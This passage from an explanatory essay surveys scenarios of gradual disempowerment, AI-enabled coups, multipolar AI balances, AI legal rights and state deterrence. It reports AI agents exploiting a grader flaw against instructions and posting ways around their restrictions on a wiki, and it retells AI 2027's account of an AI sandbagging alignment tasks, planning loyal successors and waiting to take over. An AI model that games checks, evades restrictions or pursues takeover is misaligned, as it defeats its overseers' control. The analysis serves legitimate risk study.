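Kasirzadeh sets her main example in 2040, when fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over ordinary household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, so people have stopped saying what they think. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A healthy society might cope with any one of these problems, but together they make each other worse, because a government that nobody trusts will struggle to deal with mass unemployment or to organise people during a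 blackout.

Her distinction matters because researchers have tended to treat everyday harms from AI and existential risks as separate subjects. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his worries "are different" from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, whose concerns he didn't consider existentially serious. If Kasirzadeh is right, some of Gebru's concerns could be early stages of what Hinton fears. Controlling the few most powerful systems would then not be enough, and regulators would also have to watch how ordinary harms add up.

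The collapse is much easier to believe than its permanence. Financial crises and blackouts do spread from one system to another, as Kasirzadeh says, but so far societies have rebuilt after them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also points out that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is a serious problem for the 2040 story, because advanced AI needs chip factories, reliable electricity and international trade, which a society with failing power grids might not be able to supply. It's less of a problem for Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario has a growing economy, although angry voters could interrupt progress there too while their votes still counted.

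### Would honest advisers prevent it?

Critics of Kulveit and colleagues think that giving everyone a loyal, honest AI adviser far cleverer than any human would prevent most of the harm from gradually losing influence. A shareholder could ask the adviser whether the company would still be serving its owners in twenty years and, if the answer was no, vote to change course. People already own the companies and run the governments, so if everyone could afford excellent advice, they should be able to keep roughly the share of wealth and influence they started with.

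One critic argued that people would stay in charge as long as AIs didn't deceive their owners on a large scale, no powerful society gave AIs strong property rights before it was confident they were aligned, and major powers avoided all-out war. The critic added that losing any of these conditions would be disastrous in many other ways, so it may be better to protect them directly than to worry about gradual disempowerment as a separate problem.

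Few governments would have to agree, which also helps. Another researcher, replying to Critch, noted that the United States, its allies and China produce a large share of the world's output, and that great powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries over much less than human extinction. They have also avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their advisers told them that the production web was about to kill everyone, they would have the motive and the means to stop it.

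Kulveit and colleagues reply that good advice to individuals doesn't solve a collective problem. Suppose the boards of ten companies review their AI's major decisions. A company that drops these reviews gains 5 points by moving faster, but it also makes the economry harder for anyone to understand or control, which takes 1 point from each of the ten companies. Whatever the others do, a company gains a net 4 points by dropping its reviews, and an honest adviser will say so. If all ten drop them, each gains 5 points and loses 10, so every company ends up 5 points worse off even though every adviser was honest.

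A clever adviser would also notice this and suggest an agreement between the ten. One of Kulveit's co-authors thinks the dispute depends on whether such agreements get easier or harder to reach as everyone gets smarter together, and isn't sure which. AI diplomats might end an arms race, but they might also compete to be the first to make a threat they can't take back. A weaker country might also refuse a complicated deal because it expects to lose its power anyway.

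The same co-author compares people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest next to a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for their interests, but other humans care only about their own growth and keep offering or demanding huge sums for the land. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. The comparison assumes much of what the critics deny. A monkey with a large enough index fund would get richer as the city did and could pay the rent, unless the city taxed the fund away or stopped respecting monkeys' property.

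People also ignore good advice. A commenter on the paper pointed out that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, but he imposed them anyway. Governments have had clear warnings about climate change for decades. An AI adviser that does what its user wants is not much help to someone who would rather not ask for advice, or who prefers one that flatters them.

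The critics make the stronger case about Critch's ending, because it is hard to believe that leaders with honest advisers would let the oxygen run out. They are less convincing about a slow loss of influence, because the people who gain from it at each stage are becoming better able to block a correction.

### An experiment with 100 agents

There is very little direct evidence about how large groups of AIs behave. In a June call for research, Google DeepMind (2026) said that we lack tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in such groups. Most safety tests examine one model at a time.

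The company's own study of cheating in a simulated mathematics conference is one of the more detailed attempts so far. According to Clark in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*, the company gave 71 problems, some simple and others unsolved, to 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents were told that proofs had to be genuine and that cheating would earn no credit. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a library of every solution the automatic grader had accepted. They could also send complaints to the organisers, but nobody read these as they came in.

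The agents solved 37 problems correctly in the first 57 minutes. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader, and within another 27 minutes the group had exploited it to pass the remaining 34.

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Cheated despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and objected |
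| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed the cheating |

The agents that switched to cheating behaved somewhat like the boards in Critch's scenario. Once the grader had accepted a solution to a problem, no other agent could claim that problem, so an agent working on an honest proof could lose all its work if another submitted a fake one with almost no effort. Some of those that switched also saw the grader accept fake proofs and concluded that the threatened punishment would not be carried out.

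The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheats by 24 to 14 but couldn't stop them. Several suggested repairs to the grader, but they had no way to challenge a solution, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. The researchers recommend giving agents ways to settle disputes, along with penalties that increase for repeated offences.

This is decent evidence that competition can wear down an agent's reluctance to break a rule, and that objectors need both good intentions and some power to enforce rules. It is much weaker evidence about societies. All the agents were copies of one model, so they may share quirks that a more varied group wouldn't have. The episode lasted under an hour and a half, and most of the group missed the cheating because it happened so fast. Voters and courts would have years to notice that people were losing influence. The agents also broke an explicit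 rule, but gradual disempowerment could happen with everyone obeying the law, so whistleblowers would have no violation to report.

Clark also describes an incident outside the laboratory which suggests that human attention can make a large difference. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's were supposed to read the internet for a task but not write to it. They found a way to post on an obscure German wiki and left 18,000 messages there, many of them sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. Their activity plummeted a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company stepped in. OpenAI could do so because it still controlled the agents and lost little by stopping them. A government that relied on such agents for most of its revenue would find it much harder to stop them.

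## Obedient AI controlled by a few people

People who doubt that humans will gradually lose their influence often assume that AI will stay loyal to its owners. But if it does, a few of those owners could gain more power than any king or dictator has ever had, and could use that power to carry out a human takeover.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed story with two endings that diverge in October 2027. Alignment works in one ending and a small committee controls the AI, while in the other, misaligned AI kills everyone. The story draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

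### The story up to the vote

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses its AI to speed up its own research. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. By January 2027 a newer model triples the pace, and China steals that model a month later. China has merged its AI companies into one project under DeepCent, another fictional company, but by August it has only 10% of the world's AI computing power, compared with OpenBrain's 20%.

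In September 2027 OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, and they make a year's progress on algorithms every week. Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded real honesty only where somebody could check. As a result, it cares about succeeding and treats its makers' rules as a nuisance. When the company has it design a successor, Agent-4 plans to make the new AI loyal to Agent-4.

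The researchers find evidence against Agent-4, but not proof. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

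### Two endings, two votes apart

The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, so two members changing their votes would turn one ending into the other.

After the vote to carry on, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Senior officials come to rely on Agent-5's advice. Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup by the end of 2027, but people might still unplug it, so it waits and mostly follows the rules. It persuades the American armed forces that they need its weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. For a couple of years most people live very well on a generous basic income. Then in 2030, when people are only in the way of new factories, the AI kills them all with biological weapons. MIRI expects this patient kind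 of takeover.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to write to each other in English. Researchers then question isolated copies, which contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. It goes back to models that reason in readable English. The first, Safer-1, is still misaligned and speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but its overseers can see what it is planning. They try many training methods, checking the results by reading the models' reasoning, until they get an aligned model. By April 2028 they have a superintelligence, Safer-4.

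OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down. To restore it, the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of five rival American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which now has half the world's total. The committee grows to include five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President. A few of them fantasise about taking over the world.

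### A treaty that enforces itself

Both endings avoid a war between America and China in the same way. The American and Chinese superintelligences together design a new AI, Consensus-1, to carry out a compromise between them. In the slowdown ending, its first priority is to enforce a treaty, whatever anyone later orders it to do. The two countries gradually replace their old chips with ones that can run only treaty-compliant AI, and inspect each other's progress. *AI 2027* argues that anyone who can align a superintelligence with a set of rules can also align one with a treaty. Neither country has to trust the other, because a country that backs out would have to fight the new AI already running on some of its own chips.

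We can test this by treating computing power as military strength. If each country has 100 units and has replaced 30% of its chips, one that backs out has 70 units against 130. But in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power. If America has 500 units and China has 100, and America backs out at the same stage, it has 350 units against 250 and could win. America becomes the weaker side only after replacing more than 40% of its chips. Replacing the most important chips first, as suggested in the scenario, would shorten this dangerous period but might not remove it.

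The treaty also protects only the parties that actually wrote it. In the race ending, both AIs are misaligned, and Consensus-1 serves them rather than the two countries. In the slowdown ending, China's AI is still misaligned and secretly betrays China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. It tells Beijing about a decoy treaty, while Safer-4 reports the whole deal to the White House. Around 2030, the AIs help overthrow the Chinese government in a bloodless coup that leads to elections. People who can't understand how a treaty-enforcing AI works have to trust someone else's account of what it will enforce.

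### Who is in charge after the slowdown?

By 2030 the slowdown ending looks like a success, though at most twenty people give the most powerful AI its orders. Poverty has disappeared, there are cures for many diseases, and countries are joining a world government that the United States plainly controls. Machines haven't displaced humanity, because the most powerful AI obeys the people in charge of it.

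Americans still vote in 2028, and the election is mostly fair because enough committee members choose to give both candidates the same help from AI. The public gets its own version of Safer-4, with secret instructions to make people feel better about AI, and the Vice President wins easily. Ordinary citizens are rich and mostly free, but they have political influence only for as long as the committee allows it, so this outcome also falls short of broad human control.

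The scenario presents this arrangement as unlikely to last and describes two plausible continuations. If some members plotted against democracy, others could warn Congress or the press. A divided committee couldn't turn all the AIs against Congress, so power might spread to Congress and eventually back to the public. Alternatively, ambitious members might purge their rivals. Some would be afraid to give up power because superintelligent investigators might discover their past crimes. The struggle would probably be over by 2028, and outsiders might not learn who had won until years later.

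AI 2027 describes its slowdown ending as a best guess at how people could muddle through, with some luck. It doesn't recommend this path, and it says the ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment.

### What the authors have changed since 2025

The authors, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035. They now also forecast when AI will become an "automated coder", one so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

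In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the story's pace. Kokotajlo thought AI was making programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast, and that an automated coder would make them about 20 times as fast. He also thought the gain, meaning the speed AI adds, was doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 times a programmer's unaided speed would take the gain just over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to an automated coder in spring 2028. These forecasts assume that only technical limits slow AI down.

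The group also admits some mistakes. China doesn't seem to have merged its AI companies, and AI has not risen in public surveys as the group expected. The mistake about China matters most for the endings, because fear of a close Chinese rival makes the committee reluctant to stop and leads the President to merge the American companies.

Their next scenario, *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026), is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. One reader who admired the plan doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands, and asked why the American government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies, which many voters dislike.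 If the reader is right, a slowdown could end with the same few people in control as in the 2025 story, unless it comes with rules about who commands the AI. The plan also includes a citizen's dividend, and the average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s, but that money wouldn't give people any say over the AI.

### Why rulers have needed other people

In *AI 2027*, the committee members who dream of taking over hold back partly because they fear their allies might lose their nerve and betray them. This fear has long protected people from would-be dictators, because even dictators have had to rely on others, such as soldiers and officials. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. *Liberty by Design* makes a similar argument about automated institutions. Most soldiers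 would refuse an order to fire on civilians, and employees sometimes refuse illegal tasks or report them, but an obedient machine would carry out the order without reporting it.

Suppose a coup needs the help of 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and the plotters need only 20 people, the chance rises to 82%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but soldiers often join a coup because they expect others to join. The first figure is therefore too low, but plotters who need fewer people still face less risk of betrayal.

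*AI-Enabled Coups* describes three routes to power. A president or general could replace human staff with AI that is loyal only to them. The leaders of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to them, and governments and armies might then buy these systems without knowing about the loyalty. Or a few officials could keep exclusive access to the best AI for planning, persuasion and weapons design, and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup.

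These routes can combine. In *AI 2027*, a chief executive with formal authority over the company's AI could order it to make its successors secretly loyal to him or her, which might not be illegal. The takeover might not involve the army, since the country could keep holding elections while AI manipulated opinion well enough to decide them. Afterwards the new ruler could replace even loyal supporters with machines, so people who understood this would have a good reason not to help.

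### What could stop such a group?

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, watch the leading companies more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The committee in *AI 2027* also adopts some protections, letting all its members see what any of them asks the AI and requiring the whole committee's approval to change the AI's rules.

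These measures are sensible, but they would often restrain the same people who would have to adopt them. Some may still agree, because each has reason to fear that someone else will seize power first. Checking for secret loyalties is harder, because people can't yet reliably understand a system's motives. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also warns that badly executed plans could backfire. For instance, people seeking power would have a strong incentive to capture a body set up to oversee all advanced AI.

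Competition between companies would help against some of these plots. If three companies each supply a third of an army's AI, and one secretly makes its systems loyal to its own leaders, those leaders would control only a third of the force. But if all three companies' systems obey the president, having three suppliers does nothing to stop the president.

Rivals also tend to catch up. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* predicts that other companies, and eventually open models, will match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos. This could prevent some coups by making it harder for one group to keep such abilities to itself, but it could make others easier by letting a smaller group attack important computer systems at a critical moment.

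Competition between countries is less reassuring. A foreign rival can deter an American dictator from invading other countries, but it can't easily reverse a coup inside a nuclear power. In *AI 2027*, the race with China is the reason for merging the American AI companies, which ends the competition between them.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also from the AI Futures Project, explores a closer race in which two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain. In one reader's account of the scenario, a treaty-enforcing AI rules the Earth, one misaligned AI is limited to a quarter of the resources in space and another to half, and people and companies divide the rest. A single scenario is weak evidence about what would happen, but this one describes how competition could end with the world divided among AIs and without power returning to the public.

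### Is a human ruler better than a misaligned AI?

A human ruler would probably want other people to exist. Greenblatt thought that slight concern for people might lead an AI to spare them, and most humans have at least that much concern for others. A dictator with the wealth of a superintelligent economy could also make everyone rich with a tiny fraction of it. On this view, human rule is much better than a takeover by an AI that cares only about paperclips.

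But people who seize power aren't typical. According to the scenario, larger groups are more likely to include members who care about outsiders, which is a reason to prefer a committee to a single ruler. A ruler might also be cruel or vengeful, whereas an AI whose goal is to compute digits of pi has no reason to cause suffering for its own sake. Human rule is therefore probably better on average, but its worst cases could be worse than extinction.

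The comparison also treats the two kinds of takeover as alternatives, when an attempt at one could lead to the other. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI is secretly misaligned and would take over if nobody stopped it, and human overseers would stop it half the time. Without a coup, there is a 10% chance that the AI takes over and a 90% chance that nobody does. If plotters get rid of the overseers, the chance of an AI takeover rises to 20%, and in the other 80% of cases the plotters rule.

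### How better alignment could make this more likely

Even perfect intent alignment leaves open whom the AI obeys. *Extreme power concentration*, a research agenda on LessWrong, argues that if the alignment problem were solved, AI would give immense power to the people who control it because they would need other people less and less. Some would-be dictators in *AI 2027* hesitate because the AI might betray them, and better intent alignment would remove that worry.

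Suppose that AI which doesn't reliably obey its operators takes over half the time, while AI that does obey them leads to a human takeover 20% of the time. Improving the chance of obedience from 50% to 90% changes the risks as follows:

| | 50% chance that AI obeys | 90% chance that AI obeys |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 25% | 5% |
| Human takeover | 10% | 18% |
| Either | 35% | 23% |

The world is safer overall, but a human takeover is almost twice as likely. If obedient AI led to a human takeover 60% of the time instead, the total risk would rise from 55% to 59%. So the case for working on intent alignment alone depends on how well institutions would restrain the people who control obedient AI.

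Some alignment research reduces both risks. Methods for reading an AI's reasoning can expose a secret loyalty to the chief executive as well as the AI's own secret plans. Developers could also train AI to refuse orders that break the law, which would be a limited form of value alignment. But the AI would then have to judge what the law requires, and a president who wanted to stay in power might first change the law or invent an emergency. *AI 2027* suggests that military AI could stay out of genuinely unclear constitutional crises and leave them to human soldiers. That would help only while those soldiers were still strong enough to decide the outcome.

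## A lasting balance among many AIs and humans

A few people commanding obedient AI would be dangerous because nobody else could resist them, as would a single misaligned superintelligence. One answer is to keep power divided among many humans and AIs so that none can rule the rest. Competition among them might still leave people poor, but supporters think this gives humanity better odds than relying on one ruler.

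In their 2023 draft *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many superintelligences would be safer than one. In their thought experiment, each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a ruler that shares its values. But if a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be "our aligned advocates", and people can join coalitions with them, as small states do with larger ones.

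### How many advocates would be enough?

Their argument needs a "critical mass" of aligned AIs, but they don't estimate how large it is. If each AI has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance of getting enough of them is:

| Share that must be aligned | One AI | Ten AIs | 100 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| At least 10% | 10% | 65% | 55% |
| At least 20% | 10% | 26% | 0.2% |
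| At least 30% | 10% | 7% | Almost zero |

Ten AIs are much better than one if a single aligned AI can protect us, but slightly worse if we need three. As the number of AIs grows, the aligned share settles close to 10%, so a world of 100 AIs is fairly safe if we need 5% of them to be aligned and close to hopeless if we need 20%.

The AIs' chances of being aligned may not be independent either. If every company uses the same training method, their AIs might all turn out aligned or all turn out misaligned, and the chance of having at least one advocate would stay at 10%. This would improve our chances if we needed three advocates. The AIs' chances are probably partly correlated, since AI companies copy one another's methods but don't train identical systems. If there is a 50% chance that all ten AIs turn out the same way and a 50% chance that they are independent, the chance of at least one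 advocate is 38%.

Developers could make the AIs more varied, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that a single alignment method would then be less likely to work on all of them. Even if variety halved each AI's chance of being an advocate to 5%, ten independent AIs would have a 40% chance of including one advocate but only a 1% chance of including three.

How many aligned AIs we need depends mostly on how easy it is to attack. Every large society has some criminals, and it survives because everyone else can usually contain them. If AIs can contain one another equally well, a misaligned one needn't be a disaster, and developers can learn from it and build a better one. They wouldn't get that second chance in a world where the first AI takes everything. But if any single AI could kill everyone, all ten would have to be aligned, and the chance of that is one in ten billion.

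People might also die in a war between AIs that aren't hostile to them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that if such wars were likely enough, taking the one-time risk of a single AI could be safer. As a rough estimate, if there is a 65% chance that ten AIs include an advocate, one advocate is enough, and each year brings a 1% chance of a war that kills everyone, humanity's chance of survival drops below 10% in less than 190 years. So a balance that is acceptable for a few decades isn't good enough for the long run unless the risk of war keeps falling.

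### Getting through the first attack

A balance also has to last through its first few weeks, when one AI may be ready before the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this using the time it takes to prepare an attack, the time it takes to prepare a defence, and the second AI's lag behind the first. The first AI wins if it can prepare its attack in less time than the lag and the defence combined.

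Suppose an attack by the first AI takes 30 days, and a second AI arrives 15 days after the first and needs 3 days to build a defence. The second AI is safe by day 18, and both survive. If the attack takes 6 days and the second AI arrives 60 days after the first, the attack comes while the second AI is still in development.

The length of takeoff doesn't matter in this model because both AIs have to go through it, whereas Bostrom thought it mattered a great deal. The conclusions differ because the model assumes that a finished defence always works, however strong the attacker is, which seems doubtful if takeoff accelerates.

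Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect attack to be quicker than defence, at least while neither side has invested much. If a program has 100 security flaws and the attacker and the defender each find one at random, the attacker gets in 99% of the time. If the defender has fixed 99 of them and the attacker finds ten at random, the attacker gets in only 10% of the time. Defenders who can find almost every flaw do well, which is one reason to want AI that finds and repairs flaws automatically.

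A larger number of AIs also helps to keep the balance, because an AI that wants to rule alone has to defeat every rival. If it has a 90% chance of defeating each of nine rivals, its chance of defeating them all is 39%. It also may not know that it is first, which would give it more reason to spend its time on defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore favour keeping AIs uncertain about their rivals and ensuring that an AI loses a lot if its attack fails. They are less sure about encouraging more AI projects, because more projects make it harder for humanity to agree not to build dangerous AI, or to find and disable it.

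All of this assumes that AIs fight instead of making deals. The reasoning is that a weaker AI gains nothing by conceding to a stronger one that would still profit from attacking afterwards. Goldstein has since worked with the law professor Peter Salib on how the law might make promises between humans and AIs easier to believe.

### Contracts and property for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from how the law treats AI now. A company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will, so a misaligned AI has good reason to strike first. They describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which "attack" covers anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals:

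| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't help, because they already expect to be deleted.

Salib and Goldstein think that the obvious remedy, giving AIs a right not to be deleted, would be fragile. Such a right takes something from people and gives it to AIs, so people would always be tempted to repeal it. It also works only if exploiting the AIs yields enough for both sides. To make obedience more attractive than war, people would have to leave the AIs more than 1,000 while keeping more than 3,000 for themselves, which is possible if the total is 5,000 but not if it is 3,999.

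Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue those who harm them. A treaty not to destroy each other would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it, but a court could easily enforce an ordinary sale, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. In their model, each sale gives each side 3 points, so after 1,667 sales each has more than the 5,000 points it could have gained by attacking.

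This calculation leaves out discounting, so it counts a sale in the distant future as fully as one today. Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic in saying that including it would generally just raise the number of sales needed. If there is a 1% chance after each sale that trade ends for good, the expected total is 300 points, however patient the two sides are. The total exceeds 5,000 only if that chance is less than 0.06%. That chance could be higher if sales became more valuable over time, but an AI that is quickly overtaking people might well expect them to have less to offer each year.

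Trust matters even when trade is worth more than war. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 points to an AI, it still does better by attacking when it thinks people are more than 50% likely to attack. Salib and Goldstein recognise that mutual attack remains a stable outcome in their model. They think legal rights would help partly by showing AIs that people intend to trade. This is plausible if the rights have been in force for years, but much less so if they are new.

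They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but the people in these studies could not copy themselves or manage without other people's work. Salib and Goldstein also say that fear of a rising rival may have caused the First World War. The countries that fought it had been trading heavily with one another.

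### When AIs no longer need to trade

Contract rights do not restrain an AI so powerful that it could defeat people with almost no effort or risk and has no use for their work. Salib and Goldstein think AIs could remain below that level for a long time because of comparative advantage. An AI that is better than people at everything still has limited time and computing power, so it gains by leaving the least valuable jobs to people.

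This is sound economics, but it guarantees only that people will still trade, not that they can live on what they earn. The worker in the copying economy whose wage fell to 2 dollars an hour was still trading. Salib and Goldstein accept that if AIs were short of something people also need, such as energy, keeping people alive could be more trouble than it was worth.

Property rights could also speed up the transfer of wealth from people to AIs. If AIs start with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while people's grows by 5%, AIs will own half of all wealth after about 34 years. Every sale could be voluntary, and people would be about five times as rich as when they started, but AIs could soon have no need to trade with them.

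Salib and Goldstein respond by attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, or to spend money on weapons or political influence. AIs would have no right to privacy, and no right to copy themselves, since their population could soon far exceed ours. An AI that broke the rules would face a penalty based on how much the offence helped it gain power, even if nobody had been harmed yet. Penalties could deter AIs because they would now have property to lose.

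These duties are a clear improvement on rights alone, but they would be hard to enforce because officials would have to understand what a far more capable system was doing with its money. The rules might also change. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) predicts that AI agents will use contracts and courts and also shape the law, including the rules that govern them. A ban on buying influence is most useful before AIs have any influence, so legislators would have to get it right early.

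### Alliances among AIs

Salib and Goldstein model only two players, humans and AIs. They defend this choice by noting that the first human-level AI might exist as millions of copies that share the same goals and act together. If so, their proposal might keep the peace between two blocs, but the result would not be a balance among many.

*Against Coercion* (2026) offers a reason to expect more division. It argues that AIs would benefit from a legal order because it would protect them from each other as well as from people. Under its proposal, each AI would own the computing power it needs to exist and its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The paper leaves for later debate how to count AIs that can copy themselves, but the answer matters a great deal. If every copy is entitled to enough computing power to run, an AI can claim more property by making more copies.

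Even AIs that distrust each other might agree to rob us. Whether they would gain depends on how much a war would destroy. Suppose people own 20% of the world's resources and ten AIs own 8% each. If the AIs could take our share without a war and split it evenly, each would end up with 10%. If the war destroyed a fifth of everything, a figure Salib and Goldstein use in one of their examples, each would end up with 8% of the original total, the same as before. If it destroyed only a twentieth, each would gain from the alliance, ending up with 9.5%.

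People might therefore be safe for as long as AIs would lose more by robbing them than their property is worth. Salib and Goldstein mention one grim way to increase that loss, a system that automatically destroys resources AIs value if they take over. It might deter an attack, but a false alarm could set it off.

AIs might also hesitate to take human property because doing so would set a precedent for the strong taking from the weak. Weaker AIs could be the next targets, so they have a motive to defend everyone's property, including ours. But this protection lasts only if they see humans as covered by the same property rules as themselves. Humans, for example, have taken land from animals for thousands of years without making their own property rights less secure.

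We might also be useful as allies. If one group of AIs controls 48% of military strength, another controls 47% and people have the other 5%, either group could win with our help. Small states sometimes benefit from this position. But the two groups could also settle their differences and divide our 5% between them, as the two misaligned AIs in the race ending of *AI 2027* do when they compromise at humanity's expense. A few aligned AIs within those groups would help a lot, because they could refuse the deal or warn us about it.

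### Deterrence between states

Governments might preserve a balance without trusting any AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state trying to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could lose its independence if the state keeps control of the AI, or its population if the state loses control, so it has reason to act whichever outcome it expects.

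The sabotage could begin with spying and move on to secretly tampering with an AI's training. If that failed, a state could openly attack the computers that control a data centre's cooling, and then bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think it would be very hard to protect a project from all this. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

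They believe that this form of deterrence already exists but that governments have to maintain it. Each side should make clear in advance how it would respond to a dangerous project. Data centres should be far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. Inspectors should distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services, perhaps with the help of AI that can check a site without revealing its secrets. The powers should also agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

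Nuclear deterrence is a partly reassuring precedent, because no nuclear power has used its weapons in war since 1945. But a dangerous AI project may be harder to identify than a nuclear explosion, because it may look very much like a harmless project. If rivals examine ten large training runs a year and have a 2% chance of wrongly judging each one a threat, there is about an 18% chance each year of at least one false alarm, which could lead to a missile strike.

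The opposite mistake becomes more likely as AI speeds up. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a project whose AI researchers make ten years of progress in one. A government that took two months to confirm reports of such a project would be acting on information that was, in effect, 20 months out of date.

Even if deterrence works, it creates a balance among states, not among superintelligent AIs. Hendrycks and colleagues hope it will produce a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. That would give us more time, but we would still need a way to live alongside superintelligent AIs once they existed.

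### Defensive and decentralised technology

Some technologists want to keep power spread out by making everyone harder to attack. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for developing defensive technologies faster than offensive ones. The aim is for ordinary people and small countries to be able to defend themselves without having to rely on a powerful protector.

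Part of the technology already exists. An operating-system core called seL4 gives each component of a computer access only to what it needs, so a hacker who breaks into one component can't take over the rest. Its developers have mathematically proved that the components stay separate, and it withstood a hacking challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One form of encryption would let several organisations train an AI together without showing each other their data, but it is still too cumbersome for large systems. Supporters also want many specialised AIs, each very good at one kind of science, to do work that might otherwise go to a single general agent.

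Defenders can get a head start as well. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their software first. A company can do this only while it is ahead. It also has to decide who counts as a defender, and giving one company that power conflicts with the plan's aim of spreading power out.

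The approach is most promising for software, where a repair can reach millions of machines overnight, and much less promising for biology. Hendrycks and colleagues see a strong advantage for the attacker in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where old equipment is often hard to repair. Where attackers have the advantage, spreading a capability widely is dangerous. If each group able to make a plague has a 0.1% chance of releasing it in a given year, the yearly risk of a release is about 1% with ten such groups and about 63% with 1,000.

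Decentralisation also conflicts with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues want large AI projects to stay easy to sabotage, so that no state dares to attempt world domination. Securing computers better and spreading them over thousands of sites would make everyone safer from ordinary attacks, but would also protect a project that was trying to take over the world. For similar reasons, an aligned AI would find it harder to stop a misaligned one. Governments could try to secure hospitals and power grids while leaving the largest data centres exposed, but the same improvements in software would probably protect both.

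## A single enforcer with limited powers over a plural world

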